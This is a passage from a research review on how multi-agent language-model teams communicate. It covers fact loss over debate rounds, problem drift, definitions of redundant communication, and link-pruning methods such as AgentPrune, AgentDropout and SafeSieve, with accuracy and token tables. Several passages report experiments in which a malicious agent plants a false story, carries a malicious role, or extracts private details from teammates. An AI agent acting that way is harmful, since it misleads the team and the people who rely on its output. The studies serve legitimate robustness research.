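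The most recent retrieval results are much better. OpenAI reports scores on MRCR, a test in which the model has to reproduce the reply to one of several nearly identical requests in a long conversation. The other replies are distractors of the kind that made Liu's small models fail. With eight such requests and 512,000 to a million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and GPT-6 Astra 96.3%. Between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, Astra scored 100%.

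A model that retrieves information well from a text may still reason poorly over it. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), GPT-5.5 remained highly accurate on logical deductions up to a depth of 16, but its accuracy fell at depths of 20 to 22. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell sharply between depths of 14 and 16. The inputs were well within both models' context windows. But deeper problems also had longer inputs, so it is unclear how much of the decline was due to length.

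### From one model to a team

All these experiments test how a single model responds to its input. Applying the results to teams is an inference, and it is stronger for some mechanisms than for others.

Length alone is a weak explanation for failures in short debates. In the earlier example with six agents and four rounds, each agent ended up with 5,400 tokens of messages. Neutral text of that length barely reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's performance on the secret-code task, and current models are far more capable. Length alone is a more plausible explanation for failures in agents that work for hours and accumulate hundreds of thousands of tokens of code and tool output, particularly if they run on older models.

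Conflicting statements and irrelevant reasoning are better candidate explanations, because teams of agents produce both. They propose different figures, revise them and quote each other's mistakes. Jin and colleagues' noise test comes closest to this, because one copy of a model continued another's work. But the researchers inserted the noise themselves, and neither copy could ask the other what a sentence meant. Patel's experiment with mixed task notes used scripted agents.

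The evidence on imitation is the hardest to apply to multi-agent systems, because Wan, Cao and colleagues studied a model's attention to its own replies, while an agent usually receives its teammates' messages as outside input. An agent may well copy its teammates too, but it could do so because their messages are persuasive, which is a different problem from inertia.

To separate these causes in a team, researchers would have to replace the teammates' messages with neutral text of the same length and keep the reasoning budget fixed. Bertalanič and Fortuna took a step toward this with a control that used reasoning about unrelated problems, but the two small models they tested reacted very differently.

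## What is lost as a discussion runs for more rounds?

Over a long discussion, agents can lose facts they started with and correct answers they had already reached. Most of the evidence on lost facts comes from Wan and colleagues, who measured factual attrition with a framework called DelibTrace. Other researchers have measured how accuracy changes with the number of rounds, and their results are more mixed.

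### How DelibTrace follows a fact

In one case, a Reddit poster has booked a trip abroad with a boyfriend whose passport expired in 2018. After several reminders, the poster plans to say nothing more and to travel alone if he misses the renewal deadline. The agents discuss whether the poster is in the wrong.

GPT-5 prepared each case by breaking its background into short, self-contained facts and merging those that overlapped. It marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone judges the issue. It then sorted the facts into four overlapping partial views, as different people might have of the same event. Each agent received one view and an assigned answer, yes or no. The dataset had 710 ethics cases on which human readers had disagreed and 1,044 based on news articles. The average news case had about 16 facts, 8 of them critical, and an agent started with about 5. The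 critical labels are rather noisy. When human annotators had to pick the critical fact out of two, they matched GPT-5 about 77% of the time.

Before the discussion, each agent writes a post that must mention all its facts. In each of the next three rounds, it receives the question and the last posts by itself and its neighbors, then writes one paragraph with its updated view. The prompt includes an instruction to keep known facts as far as possible but doesn't list them again. GPT-5 then compares every post with the full list of facts and counts only those that the text fully supports.

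For the news cases, the table shows the share of critical facts that at least one agent still mentioned. Before the discussion, this share was 100% or just below for every model. In the chain, neighbors exchange posts in both directions.

| Model | Topology | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | All-to-all | 66% | 44% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | Chain | 70% | 39% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | All-to-all | 85% | 73% | 65% |
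| Gemini 3 Flash | Chain | 88% | 74% | 63% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | All-to-all | 92% | 80% | 72% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Chain | 93% | 82% | 71% |

Teams lost less information in the ethics cases. After three rounds of all-to-all discussion, GPT-4.1 teams still mentioned 47% of the critical facts, Gemini teams 77% and Qwen teams 78%. Agents dropped minor facts more readily than critical ones, and specific facts more readily than general ones. A laptop team that behaved this way would probably keep writing that costs matter after it had stopped mentioning the $24,000 figure.

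The scores for individual agents look much worse, but they are harder to interpret. The average GPT-4.1 agent scored 14.5% on critical facts at the end of the all-to-all news discussions. If B is the set of facts an agent started with and M is the set it now mentions, the score is

|B ∩ M| / |B ∪ M|

An agent that keeps all five of its facts and adopts three from its teammates scores 5/8, or 63%, although it has lost nothing. The team score doesn't have this problem, because the agents' starting facts together make up the full list.

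### Discussion, rewriting and brevity

A model that rewrites its own text several times tends to drop details, so some facts would disappear even without discussion. Wan and colleagues therefore ran a control in which agents revised their posts for three rounds without seeing any others. On the news cases, the share of critical facts that GPT-4.1 kept fell by 19 percentage points in this control, compared with 68 in all-to-all discussion.

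The other 49 points come from interaction, which changes several things at once. Agents in a discussion read more text, have opposing arguments to answer, and have up to three times as many facts to choose from when they fit their view into one paragraph. Only the effect of reading more text could be dilution, and the control can't separate it from the other effects.

The limited space may matter a lot. When Wan and colleagues asked the models to describe 100 news articles briefly, GPT-4.1 wrote 87 words on average, Qwen 133 and Gemini 146. GPT-4.1 also lost by far the most facts, though with only three models, that could be a coincidence.

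A model can pass on facts almost perfectly when that is its only task. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) sent short briefs with twelve facts each through six agents in a row. Each agent saw only the previous message and had to reissue the complete brief. With a strong commercial model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in each of five message formats, and all of them survived when the prompt told agents to keep every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly. Also giving each agent a small analysis task changed the result by less than two points. A model with 1.5 billion parameters kept only 61% to 82% of the facts, depending on the format.

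Zeng's agents did not have to answer opponents or defend an opinion. The contrast with DelibTrace suggests that capable models lose facts mainly when they have to turn those facts into something else, such as an argument. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) is a partial exception. It reports losses at handoffs for all six models tested, though most of the loss disappeared when the agent writing the handoff note could read the record of earlier work.

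### Does a missing fact mean dilution?

Judging by its prompts, DelibTrace follows a version of the last-round rule, and agents can't look up their original facts. If no agent mentions a fact in one round, it is therefore missing from every agent's context in the next.

This also means that the history in DelibTrace doesn't accumulate. In round three, an agent reads one post from each neighbor and one of its own, just as it did in round one. The usual explanation, that old messages bury the facts, therefore can't account for the continued losses. The pattern looks more like repeated copying with a fairly steady error rate. GPT-4.1 teams in all-to-all discussion of the news kept 66% of their critical facts in round one, 66% of the remainder in round two and 74% of what was left in round three. Gemini's rates were 85%, 86% and 89%.

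After one round, agents with more neighbors had lost slightly more critical facts, for all three models in both kinds of case. A simple dilution account also predicts this, because those agents read more text. By round three, however, all-to-all teams had kept more critical facts than chains and trees in five of the six comparisons. The exception was Gemini on the ethics cases, by less than one point. All-to-all teams probably kept more because every agent receives each fact and can repeat it, whereas in a chain only one or two neighbors do. A similarity measure would count some of those repetitions as redundant, even though they probably helped preserve the facts.

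Agents may also be right to leave out a fact, so Wan and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether the set of facts remaining anywhere in the team would significantly mislead a reader. On the news cases, the share of misleading sets rose from 34% after round one to 58% after round three. The loss therefore seems to matter in many cases, at least in GPT-5's judgment.

A second test provides weaker evidence. Teams judged ethics cases on which almost everyone agrees, and their majority verdict was wrong in 19.2% of them. The test included only cases that a single model had judged correctly from the full background, so the teams could only match it or do worse. Their agents also began with partial facts and assigned answers, and there was no comparison with teams that had kept their facts.

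When the prompt told agents to keep their original views, they disagreed for longer but lost facts at roughly the same rate, so growing agreement can't be the whole cause of the loss. A team that mixed GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen kept 60% of the critical news facts, compared with 36% for a mix of three GPT models. Teams that used only one of GPT-4.1, Gemini or Qwen already averaged 56%, though Wan and colleagues take the mixed team's 60% as a benefit of diversity.

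Wan and colleagues also placed one malicious agent with a false story in a GPT-4.1 team. The story appeared in 59% of the final outputs, although GPT-4.1 recognized every such story as false when it had the whole article. The share of critical facts in the honest agents' messages fell to 19.3%, compared with 32.2% for news without the malicious agent. Wan and colleagues instead compare the 19.3% with 46.5%, which is the figure from their ethics cases.

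### Problem drift

In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) studied how answers change over seven rounds of discussion. Three agents with different expert roles, all running on Llama 3.1 70B, worked on ten tasks and voted on a solution after every round. Becker and colleagues add up the changes in the solution's score from each round to the next, and call a negative total "problem drift". Over a whole debate, drift therefore means that the last solution scored lower than the first.

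| Task | Better after seven rounds | Worse after seven rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Translation (WMT19) | 13.2% | 69.9% |
| Paraphrasing (ETPC) | 26.5% | 69.5% |
| Summarizing (XSum) | 37.9% | 54.1% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 6.1% | 11.8% |
| Expert science questions (GPQA) | 8.1% | 8.7% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 4.0% | 8.7% |
| Filling in blanks (WinoGrande) | 6.8% | 8.6% |
| Everyday morality (ETHICS) | 5.7% | 8.2% |
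| Multistep questions (StrategyQA) | 3.7% | 5.8% |
| Algebra (AQUA-RAT) | 3.8% | 4.7% |

On every task, more debates got worse than got better. The high figures in the first three rows probably overstate the harm, because a program scored the texts in those rows by their similarity to a single reference text. In one translation debate, for example, an agent wanted to replace "such a statement" with "such a claim", a change that can lower the score without making the translation worse.

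On the other tasks, most answers did not change, and much of the decline was the net effect of some right answers becoming wrong and some wrong answers becoming right. On StrategyQA, agents abandoned 57 of 772 initially correct answers (7%) and corrected 37 of 218 wrong ones (17%). Accuracy fell despite the higher correction rate because most answers had been right at the start. The MMLU-Pro result is more worrying because agents abandoned 14% of the correct answers and corrected only 10% of the wrong ones.

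In 99% of cases, the agents first agreed within two rounds, usually long before the debate ended. On MMLU-Pro, scores fell most in round two, by 2.3 points, and by one point or less in each later round. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, likewise find that errors in reaching consensus increase in round two, when agents first see each other's answers.

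Eight experts looked for problems in excerpts from 170 debates that had drifted. They marked a lack of progress in 60 of them (35%), low-quality feedback in 45 and a lack of clarity in 43, often several in the same debate. In 29 excerpts they found none of the listed problems. Lack of progress is the category closest to communication redundancy, since it includes repetition and circular discussion. But repetition alone can't lower a score, because the score changes only if the answer does. According to Becker and colleagues, agents that have run out of new points start to propose small changes, some of which do harm. That is plausible, but the experts read only debates that had drifted, and successful debates may be just as repetitive.

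Becker and colleagues found that answers got worse, but their data give little sign that this happened because agents wandered off topic, as the name "problem drift" suggests. Their second measure, how similar the messages were to the task description, had almost no correlation with the change in score (0.024).

### Longer debates with short histories

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) varied the length of discussion, with three agents discussing StrategyQA questions for one to ten rounds before they voted. A line fitted to the accuracy scores slopes slightly downward as rounds increase, but accuracy rose abruptly between rounds nine and ten. With one dataset and three runs for each length, this is weak evidence that longer discussion lowers accuracy, and better evidence that it doesn't reliably help. Adding agents raised accuracy slightly.

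In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a similar result on Japanese legal questions. They tested Qwen3-8B with two to five agents and one to five rounds. Accuracy declined gradually with more rounds and rose modestly with more agents.

A growing history can't have caused the decline in any of these three experiments. Becker and colleagues showed agents only the previous round and the current solution, and the other two teams limited them to the last two rounds. *L-MAD* set this limit specifically to prevent context dilution. Removing old messages doesn't make extra rounds reliably helpful either. In *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, which filters earlier messages before agents read them, accuracy fluctuated as the number of rounds increased from two to ten.

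The first exchange alone can sharply lower accuracy. When Bertalanič and Fortuna had ten copies of Ministral-3-8B debate hard arithmetic problems, accuracy fell from 27.7% in round one to 18.3% in round two, then recovered slightly to 20.7%. They also looked at 100 problems that the model solved when its copies revised alone but failed in debate. In 96 of them, the team abandoned a correct answer that at least one debater had in round one, and in 56 most of the debaters had started with it.

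### When the history does pile up

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Latent Memory for Visual Multi-agent System*, offer better support for the dilution account. Their agents worked one after another on questions about images, and each received what the earlier ones had written. With Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, accuracy rose from 84.8% for a single agent to 86.6% after three turns, then declined, and was below the single agent's from the sixth turn on. Total token use grew from 557 to 16,840 over ten turns.

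Yu and colleagues then varied what agents passed on. When agents passed on everything they had written, accuracy was 0.7% higher than a single agent's after two turns but 3.8% lower after ten. When they passed on only their conclusions, accuracy stayed between 0.5% and 1.1% higher than a single agent's throughout. Both conditions had the same number of turns, so something in the additional text caused the loss, not the extra turns alone.

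The content of the full messages may have done more harm than their length. All the tokens from ten turns would fit easily into a current context window, and the experiments with single models showed that a few thousand tokens of neutral text do little harm. But the full messages also contained descriptions of the image and lines of reasoning, some of them presumably wrong, and passing on only conclusions removed these mistakes as well as shortening the text. Each turn also added another agent, so the study doesn't separate the effect of a longer discussion from that of a larger team.

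### When extra rounds help

The first round of debate is often worth having. In *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026), agents turned written business problems into mathematical optimization models. One round of debate raised accuracy on the hardest linear problems from 54.1% to 79.3%. The second and third rounds mostly made little difference. On industrial problems they raised accuracy from 71% to 74%, while on an easier test the third round lowered it from 93.4% to 92.5%.

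On harder questions, agents can benefit from somewhat more rounds. A pilot for *When Order Matters* (2026) tested three agents on 50 graduate-level science questions. Most of the improvement came between rounds one and four, and the share of questions on which all three agents agreed leveled off at about the same time. In *Reading the Room* (2026), an agent that joined a group made most of its gains by round three. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes an early finding by Yilun Du and colleagues that is consistent with these results: debates of more than four rounds perform about as well as debates of four. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a broad comparison of debate methods, reports that accuracy fluctuates or levels off with more rounds and falls slightly on competition mathematics.

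Extra rounds therefore seem to help while agents still have errors to correct or information to share, and a fixed schedule can easily run past that point. Stopping when agents agree avoids the later rounds, but it doesn't help if they agree on a wrong answer in round two. The clearest declines come from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so discussion may stop helping at a different point for the stronger models.

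## How much of what agents tell each other can be removed?

Researchers have cut a quarter to three quarters of the text that agents read on standard test questions, usually with little change in accuracy. In most of these tests, every agent had the whole question from the start, so the agents had little to tell each other. These results may not carry over to teams like the laptop buyers, in which one agent holds a fact that the others need.

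### A definition based on results

*Cut the Crap* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) gave the first formal definition of communication redundancy in teams of language models. It treats a team as a graph whose nodes are agents, and a link from one agent to another means that the second reads the first one's message. Within a round, agents act in a fixed order and links run only from earlier agents to later ones, so they can't form a loop. Links between rounds let an agent read messages from the previous round.

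Let G be the full graph and φ(G) the quality of the team's results. Communication in G is redundant if there is a subgraph G′, with the same agents but fewer links, for which

φ(G′) ≥ φ(G)

The redundant links are those in G that are missing from G′. G′ must have fewer links than G, a condition the published formula omits. Without it, G′ could be G itself, and every team would count as redundant. To save as many tokens as possible, Zhang, Yue and colleagues look for the smallest subgraph whose quality stays within a tolerance ε of the original's.

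Kim and colleagues' redundancy rate compares what agents write, but this definition depends only on how well the team does. It also applies to sets of links, not single messages. Suppose the finance agent tells both teammates about the $24,000 limit, and the requirements agent passes it on to the supplier agent, so the supplier agent receives it twice. The designer can remove either link to the supplier agent without harm, but not both.

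φ is also usually an average over many tasks. If the limit matters in only one order out of fifty, removing both links lowers φ by at most 2%, a drop that could easily go undetected in a small test.

### Random cuts

Zhang, Yue and colleagues deleted links between agents at random to show that redundancy exists. Four agents running on GPT-3.5-turbo answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In one setup, the agents had every possible link within a round. In another, they debated with every link between rounds. Accuracy rose by up to 2.83 points when the researchers removed 10% to 30% of the links.

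Four agents can have only six links within a round, so those percentages mean the cut removed about one or two. The 2.83 points are also the best of several noisy results, from different cuts and two topologies, so they are probably partly luck. The experiment shows that a small team with a weak model could lose some links without getting worse at multiple-choice questions. It can't show which messages were useless, or what would happen if a deleted link were an agent's only source for a fact.

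The rise in accuracy suggests that some of the deleted messages did harm, since deleting messages that merely added nothing would have left accuracy unchanged. *The Interaction Tax* offers a possible reason. On open-ended tasks, the first round of interaction made solutions worse 57% of the time, because agents settled on one answer instead of exploring different approaches. Random cuts may help simply by giving agents less to imitate.

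Tests on better models have found smaller gains. *AgentDropout* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared full teams with teams pruned to the links that a trained method chose, which should be a better choice than chance would make. Averaged over six tests, the pruned teams scored 0.8 points higher with Llama 3 8B, 0.6 higher with DeepSeek-V3 and less than 0.1 higher with Qwen2.5-72B.

### Deleting one kind of sentence

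In *What Do Agents Communicate?*, Chun and Ahmed (2026) kept the links between agents and deleted parts of their messages. They gave teams of three agents 4,133 problems in math, question answering and code, with up to three rounds per problem. They tried five team designs on two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, one tuned to follow instructions and one tuned for code.

GPT-4o labeled each sentence in the transcripts as a stated answer, reasoning, verification, a reference to another agent's work, or a remark that the answer was unchanged. Chun and Ahmed then reran the teams, masking all sentences of one type before other agents could read them. As a control, they masked random text of the same average length. For the code-tuned model, the control changed average accuracy by only about 0.1 points in each subject.

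Masking stated answers raised average accuracy for both models in all three subjects, by 0.3 to 8.4 points. The agents may have copied each other's conclusions less when they could see only the reasoning. Answers are among the most repeated things in a discussion, so this is some of the better evidence that repetition can do harm.

Masking the reasoning in messages lowered the instruction-tuned model's average by about one point in each subject, which seems little given that reasoning is the main content of most messages. But the math average combines large opposite effects, so it is a poor guide to whether a particular team needs the reasoning. Masking it raised accuracy by 18 points in a team whose agents worked one after another without assigned roles, but lowered accuracy by 19 points in a similar team with roles.

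Chun and Ahmed conclude that removing references and "unchanged" remarks hurts performance in math and code but improves it in question answering. Their averages only partly support this. With the code-tuned model, removing either one raised the average in all three subjects. With the instruction-tuned model, removing references lowered the question-answering average by 6.7 points.

Some of the reported changes also can't be correct as percentage points. In one design, the code-tuned model solved 34.9% of the code problems, and masking "unchanged" remarks reportedly added 70.4 points, which would bring the total to 105%. Fewer than 1% of the replies in that design contained such a remark, so masking them should have changed almost nothing. The results for masking answers and reasoning are more believable because both appear in most replies.

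Chun and Ahmed also tried adding content. They required agents to include reasoning and verification in every message, and to refer to a teammate's earlier work if they had received any. An agent that left something out had to revise its message, up to three times. With these requirements, teams solved an average of 4% to 30% of the problems they had failed both before and after a deletion, depending on the model and subject. They would probably have solved some of these on a plain second attempt too.

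### How much is new to the receiver?

A message can be redundant because the receiver already knows what it contains. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) could measure this directly in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* because their software recorded everything each agent had seen. Two agents, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, did chores in a simulated house. They started in different rooms, and each knew only what it had seen or its partner had told it.

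The main tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one version of the tests, sending a message used up a turn in which the agent could have acted, and in the other it didn't. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür checked which agents had seen each object or place that an agent mentioned by its exact simulator name.

| Who had seen the thing mentioned | Messages cost a turn | Messages were free |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sender | 59 (12%) | 31 (8%) |
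| Both agents | 110 (22%) | 95 (25%) |
| Only the receiver | 5 (1%) | 4 (1%) |
| Neither agent | 337 (66%) | 245 (65%) |

Only 12% of the mentions were of something the sender had seen and the receiver had not. Most of the other 88% were of things neither agent had seen, which the sender had either made up or expected to find, so the 88% is not a measure of repetition. The 12% may also overstate new information, because a mention still counted as new if the sender had already told the receiver about the object. The counts also miss many references in ordinary prose. When messages were free, name matching caught only about 15% of the references that a language-model judge found.

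When messaging didn't use up a turn, agents sent about three and a half times as many messages as when it did, and often repeated nearly identical status updates. They completed 41% of tasks, compared with 53% when messaging used up a turn and 71% when agents couldn't communicate at all.

If φ is the success rate, all of this communication was redundant, because the team with no links did best. But the messages would look essential if φ measured duplicated work. Without them, the two agents chose the same action on the same object in 94% of their joint decisions, compared with under 2% with costly messages.

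Discussions can also become repetitive long before agents have shared everything they know. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) had one agent try to extract private details from another in teams of four to six. The number of leaked details rose for two or three rounds and then leveled off, as the agents mostly repeated what had already leaked. Even in the topology that leaked the most, about 70% of the details stayed private. Agents have reasons to withhold private details that they wouldn't have for a spending limit, but the result suggests that repetition is not a reliable sign that a discussion is complete.

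### Where the tokens go

Token counts are easier to collect than judgments about content. *AgentTaxo* identifies duplicated tokens as a major reason teams use more tokens than single agents, and calls the excess a "communication tax". Part of it comes from agents rereading another agent's reasoning to check it.

In *Tokenomics*, Salim, Latendresse and colleagues (2026) counted tokens in ChatDev, a system in which agents play the roles of a software company's staff. They ran it with GPT-5 on 30 programming tasks. On average, 53.9% of the tokens were input, 24.4% were visible output and 21.6% were reasoning. Code review used 59.4% of all tokens, and writing the first version of the code used 8.6%.

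The share of tokens that are input is only an upper limit on duplicated reading. Salim and colleagues interpret the large share as a sign of inefficiency, but a reviewer has to read the code at least once, and their figures don't separate first readings from repeated ones. Input made up only 6.9% of the tokens in the coding phase and 80.2% in the documentation phase, which is about what one would expect from the nature of the work.

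In larger systems, agents read far more than they write. When *MegaAgent* (2024) used a large team to draft national policies, the agents read 8.46 million tokens and wrote 381,000, a ratio of about 22 to 1.

Much of this reading would occur even without teammates, because the software resends an agent's history on every turn. In *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026), 94.1% of the coding agents' input tokens were cached repeats of files, instructions and earlier tool results. Only 13 million of the roughly 186 million tokens processed in a run were new. Destefanis and Aste's coding teams reread about a thousand times as many tokens as they wrote in direct messages. In such teams, deleting messages can save only a small part of the tokens processed, even if every message is redundant.

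### How AgentPrune chooses what to cut

The method that Zhang, Yue and colleagues propose, AgentPrune, trains a mask, which is a table with a weight between 0 and 1 for every link. It uses separate masks for links within a round and links between rounds. To train them, the software creates several versions of the team, including each link with a probability equal to its weight. It runs every version on a training question, scores the answers and then adjusts the weights in the direction

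(1/M) Σ φ(G_k) ∇ log p(G_k)

where M is the number of versions, φ(G_k) is the score of version k, and p(G_k) is the probability of drawing that version with the current weights. This is a policy gradient, a standard technique from reinforcement learning. It is useful here because no one can calculate directly how a small change in a link's weight would change a language model's answer.

For example, suppose the software draws eight versions of the laptop team, and four of them have the link from finance to supplier. Three of those four stay within budget, but only one of the other four does. The formula raises the link's weight once for each successful team that has it, which is three times here. An irrelevant link that also appeared in four versions would be in about two successful teams, so its weight would rise more slowly.

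A second term in the training objective favors masks of low rank, in which a few basic patterns account for most of who sends to whom. Minimizing rank directly is computationally hard, so AgentPrune minimizes the nuclear norm, the sum of the mask's singular values. A further condition keeps the mask close to the original graph. Zhang, Yue and colleagues expect low-rank graphs to filter out noise and resist malicious messages. Low rank doesn't necessarily mean few links, since a mask of all ones has rank 1 even though it keeps every link.

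After training, the software deletes a fixed percentage of the links, those with the lowest weights, in a single step and uses the remaining links from then on. For benchmarks with many short questions, Zhang, Yue and colleagues train the mask on only five or ten questions and apply it to the rest.

Training has a cost, because each training question requires M runs instead of one. Suppose the method trains on Q′ questions out of Q and then removes a share p of the reading. Ignoring the prompts, the net saving is

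p(Q − Q′) − (M − 1)Q′

measured in units of what the full team reads for one question. With ten training questions, ten versions of the team and a 30% cut, the saving becomes positive only after 310 questions. That is no obstacle for a company that processes thousands of similar orders, but it rules the method out for a school that buys laptops once.

### Removing agents and using experience

Cutting a link reduces what the receiver reads, but the sender still writes the message. Wang and colleagues' AgentDropout also removes whole agents from individual rounds. It first trains the weights of the links within each round for accuracy alone, then drops the agents whose incoming and outgoing links have the lowest total weight. For example, the requirements agent might take part in round one but not round two. The method then resets the weights, trains them again with a low-rank term like AgentPrune's,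 and deletes the weakest remaining links. Each round has its own set of links, whereas AgentPrune uses the same set in every round.

Both methods delete links once and for all. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSieve*, remove them gradually and change the criterion along the way. At step t out of T, a link's score is

(1 − t/T) · α · S + [β₀ + (β₁ − β₀) · t/T] · C

where α, β₀ and β₁ are constants and β₁ is larger than β₀. S measures how well the two agents' roles fit together. It combines the similarity of their role descriptions with a language model's opinion of whether they complement each other. C is the link's track record, its share of the credit for all correct answers so far. At first the score depends mostly on what the roles sound like, and toward the end it depends only on results.

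SafeSieve also sorts agents into groups and first cuts weak links between groups, so that it doesn't break up agents that work well together. If this doesn't remove enough links, it deletes the lowest-scoring remaining ones. It removes any agent with no links from the team.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that language-model judges' assessments do not match the results of actually removing agents from a team, which is a good reason to give the language model's opinion less weight over time. Removing one agent at a time and measuring the effect was as good as testing many combinations at identifying the agents a team depended on, and it took much less computation.

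Other systems avoid building a dense graph. *GoAgent* (2026) assembles a team from ready-made groups, filters the links between them and reports using 17% fewer tokens than the best earlier method. *MetaGen* (2026) adapts roles and links to the task, and used 87.8% fewer tokens than a fully connected team. S²-MAD lets debaters pass on only exchanges that contain something new. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) reports that S²-MAD cut token use by up to 94.5% with little loss of accuracy.

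### Accuracy and tokens compared

The table shows accuracy in percent. AutoGen and GPTSwarm are existing frameworks for building teams, and HumanEval is a test in which models write short Python functions. The six-test averages cover MMLU, HumanEval and four math tests, but Wang and colleagues did not use exactly the same math tests as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues.

| Tested by | Model and test | Unpruned team | AgentPrune | AgentDropout | SafeSieve | Token savings |
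|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yue and colleagues | GPT-4, AutoGen, MMLU | 82.1 | 82.8 | – | – | 28% of input |
| Zhang, Yue and colleagues | GPT-4, AutoGen, HumanEval | 85.4 | 86.7 | – | – | 36% of input |
| Zhang, Yue and colleagues | GPT-4, GPTSwarm, MMLU | 84.0 | 83.1 | – | – | 68% of input |
| Zhang, Yue and colleagues | GPT-4, GPTSwarm, HumanEval | 84.5 | 85.0 | – | – | 73% of input |
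| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, six tests | 65.7 | 66.5 | 68.7 | – | See below |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B, six tests | 90.8 | 90.8 | 91.6 | – | See below |
| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3, six tests | 92.7 | 93.3 | 93.7 | – | See below |
| Zhang, Zhao and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3, six tests | – | 92.8 | 92.6 | 94.0 | – |
| Zhang, Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, six tests | – | 87.3 | 86.4 | 87.6 | – |
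| Zhang, Zhao and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3, HumanEval | 95.5 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 95.0 | AgentPrune 15%, SafeSieve 28% of all tokens |

Wang and colleagues report that AgentDropout uses on average 21.6% fewer input tokens and 18.4% fewer output tokens than earlier methods (apparently AgentPrune), not than the unpruned team. The table omits AgentPrune's results on grade-school math because the published percentages for that test don't match the published token counts.

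How much pruning saves depends heavily on how many tokens the original team used. On MMLU, the unpruned GPTSwarm team scored 1.9 points higher than the AutoGen team but read more than six times as many tokens, so it had much more to remove.

Pruning also cuts cost by a smaller percentage than it cuts input tokens. On HumanEval, the pruned AutoGen team used 36% fewer input tokens but 7% more output tokens, which are more expensive, so its total cost fell by 17%. The GPTSwarm team's input tokens fell by 73% and its cost by about half.

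The differences between the pruning methods are too small to rank them. With DeepSeek-V3, AgentDropout scored 0.5 points higher than AgentPrune in Wang and colleagues' tests and 0.2 points lower in those of Zhang, Zhao and colleagues. On a test of algebra problems, AgentDropout with the same model scored 88.3% in one paper and 91.4% in the other. That 3.1-point difference is larger than the gap between any two methods in the DeepSeek-V3 averages.

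Small samples probably explain some of this. Nearly all of Wang and colleagues' MMLU scores are multiples of 1/153, which suggests they used 153 questions. If so, AgentDropout's lead over AgentPrune with DeepSeek-V3 (90.85% versus 90.20%) is one question.

Pruning did not improve accuracy in the last row of the table, where the unpruned team did best. SafeSieve scored half a point lower, a difference of less than one of HumanEval's 164 problems. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues replaced its grouping step with deletion of the lowest-scoring links, the score fell to 93.1%, about four problems fewer than the unpruned team solved. The two versions saved nearly the same number of tokens, so this is weak evidence that which links a method cuts matters more than how many.

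### Why the savings may not carry over

Messages are easy to remove if they contribute little. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a single agent that reasoned step by step scored only 0.1 points below the unpruned team with Llama 3 8B, 0.7 below with Qwen2.5-72B and 1.4 below with DeepSeek-V3. Keeping just one agent would therefore have lowered accuracy only slightly and saved far more tokens than any pruning method. GPT-4o-mini may be an exception, since the pruned teams scored six to seven points above a single agent, but most of the single-agent scores came from a different paper.

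The benchmarks also consist mainly of short, self-contained problems. A deleted link can remove a useful argument or correction, but it can't cut an agent off from the facts of the problem. A better test would give agents different facts and measure whether the pruned team still used all of them.

Another weakness is that a trained mask reflects what was useful on average in its training questions. Suppose the laptop team trains its mask on ten orders that all cost far less than the limit. The finance agent's messages make no difference to any of them, so the method may well delete its link to the supplier agent. If it does, the next order, for $26,100, goes through even though it is over the limit. Wang and colleagues report that AgentDropout's graphs transfer well to other domains, but a team can do well on average and still fail in the rare cases that the finance agent is there to catch.

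SafeSieve updates its scores as it runs, so it can adjust after such a failure. But the updates depend on finding out which answers were correct. Benchmarks supply the correct answers, whereas a school might not discover until the end of the year that it had overspent. A link's score can also rise merely because the link was active when the team succeeded, even if the message didn't help.

Methods that work on whole links also can't remove only part of a message. If the finance agent sends a long message with one important sentence, AgentPrune must keep or delete the whole message. A filter like S²-MAD's, which passes on only new exchanges, is more precise but would block the finance agent's reminders of the limit. Such repetition is probably why Wan and colleagues' all-to-all teams usually kept more facts than their chains and trees.

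Extra links may also protect a team when one agent is unreliable, although the evidence is mixed. Zhang, Yue and colleagues gave one agent a malicious role description and found that pruning helped. The fully connected team's accuracy on MMLU fell from 83.1% to 78.4%, while the AgentPrune version's fell only from 84.7% to 83.9%. But when Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested AgentPrune against malicious agents using newer models, it lost 5.0 points on MMLU, compared with 1.2 for SafeSieve. Pruning makes a team safer if it happens to remove the malicious agent's links, but more exposed if it removes the links of an agent that would have caught the error.

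## How often do failed runs show these problems?

In one large collection of labeled transcripts, repeated steps are the most common problem, while lost history and withheld information are among the rarest. In a second collection, which contains only failed debates, a label that includes repeating other agents appears in about 6% of cases. Neither collection has a label for context dilution, and although a reader can see that an agent ignored a constraint, they usually can't tell why.

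### How MAST was built

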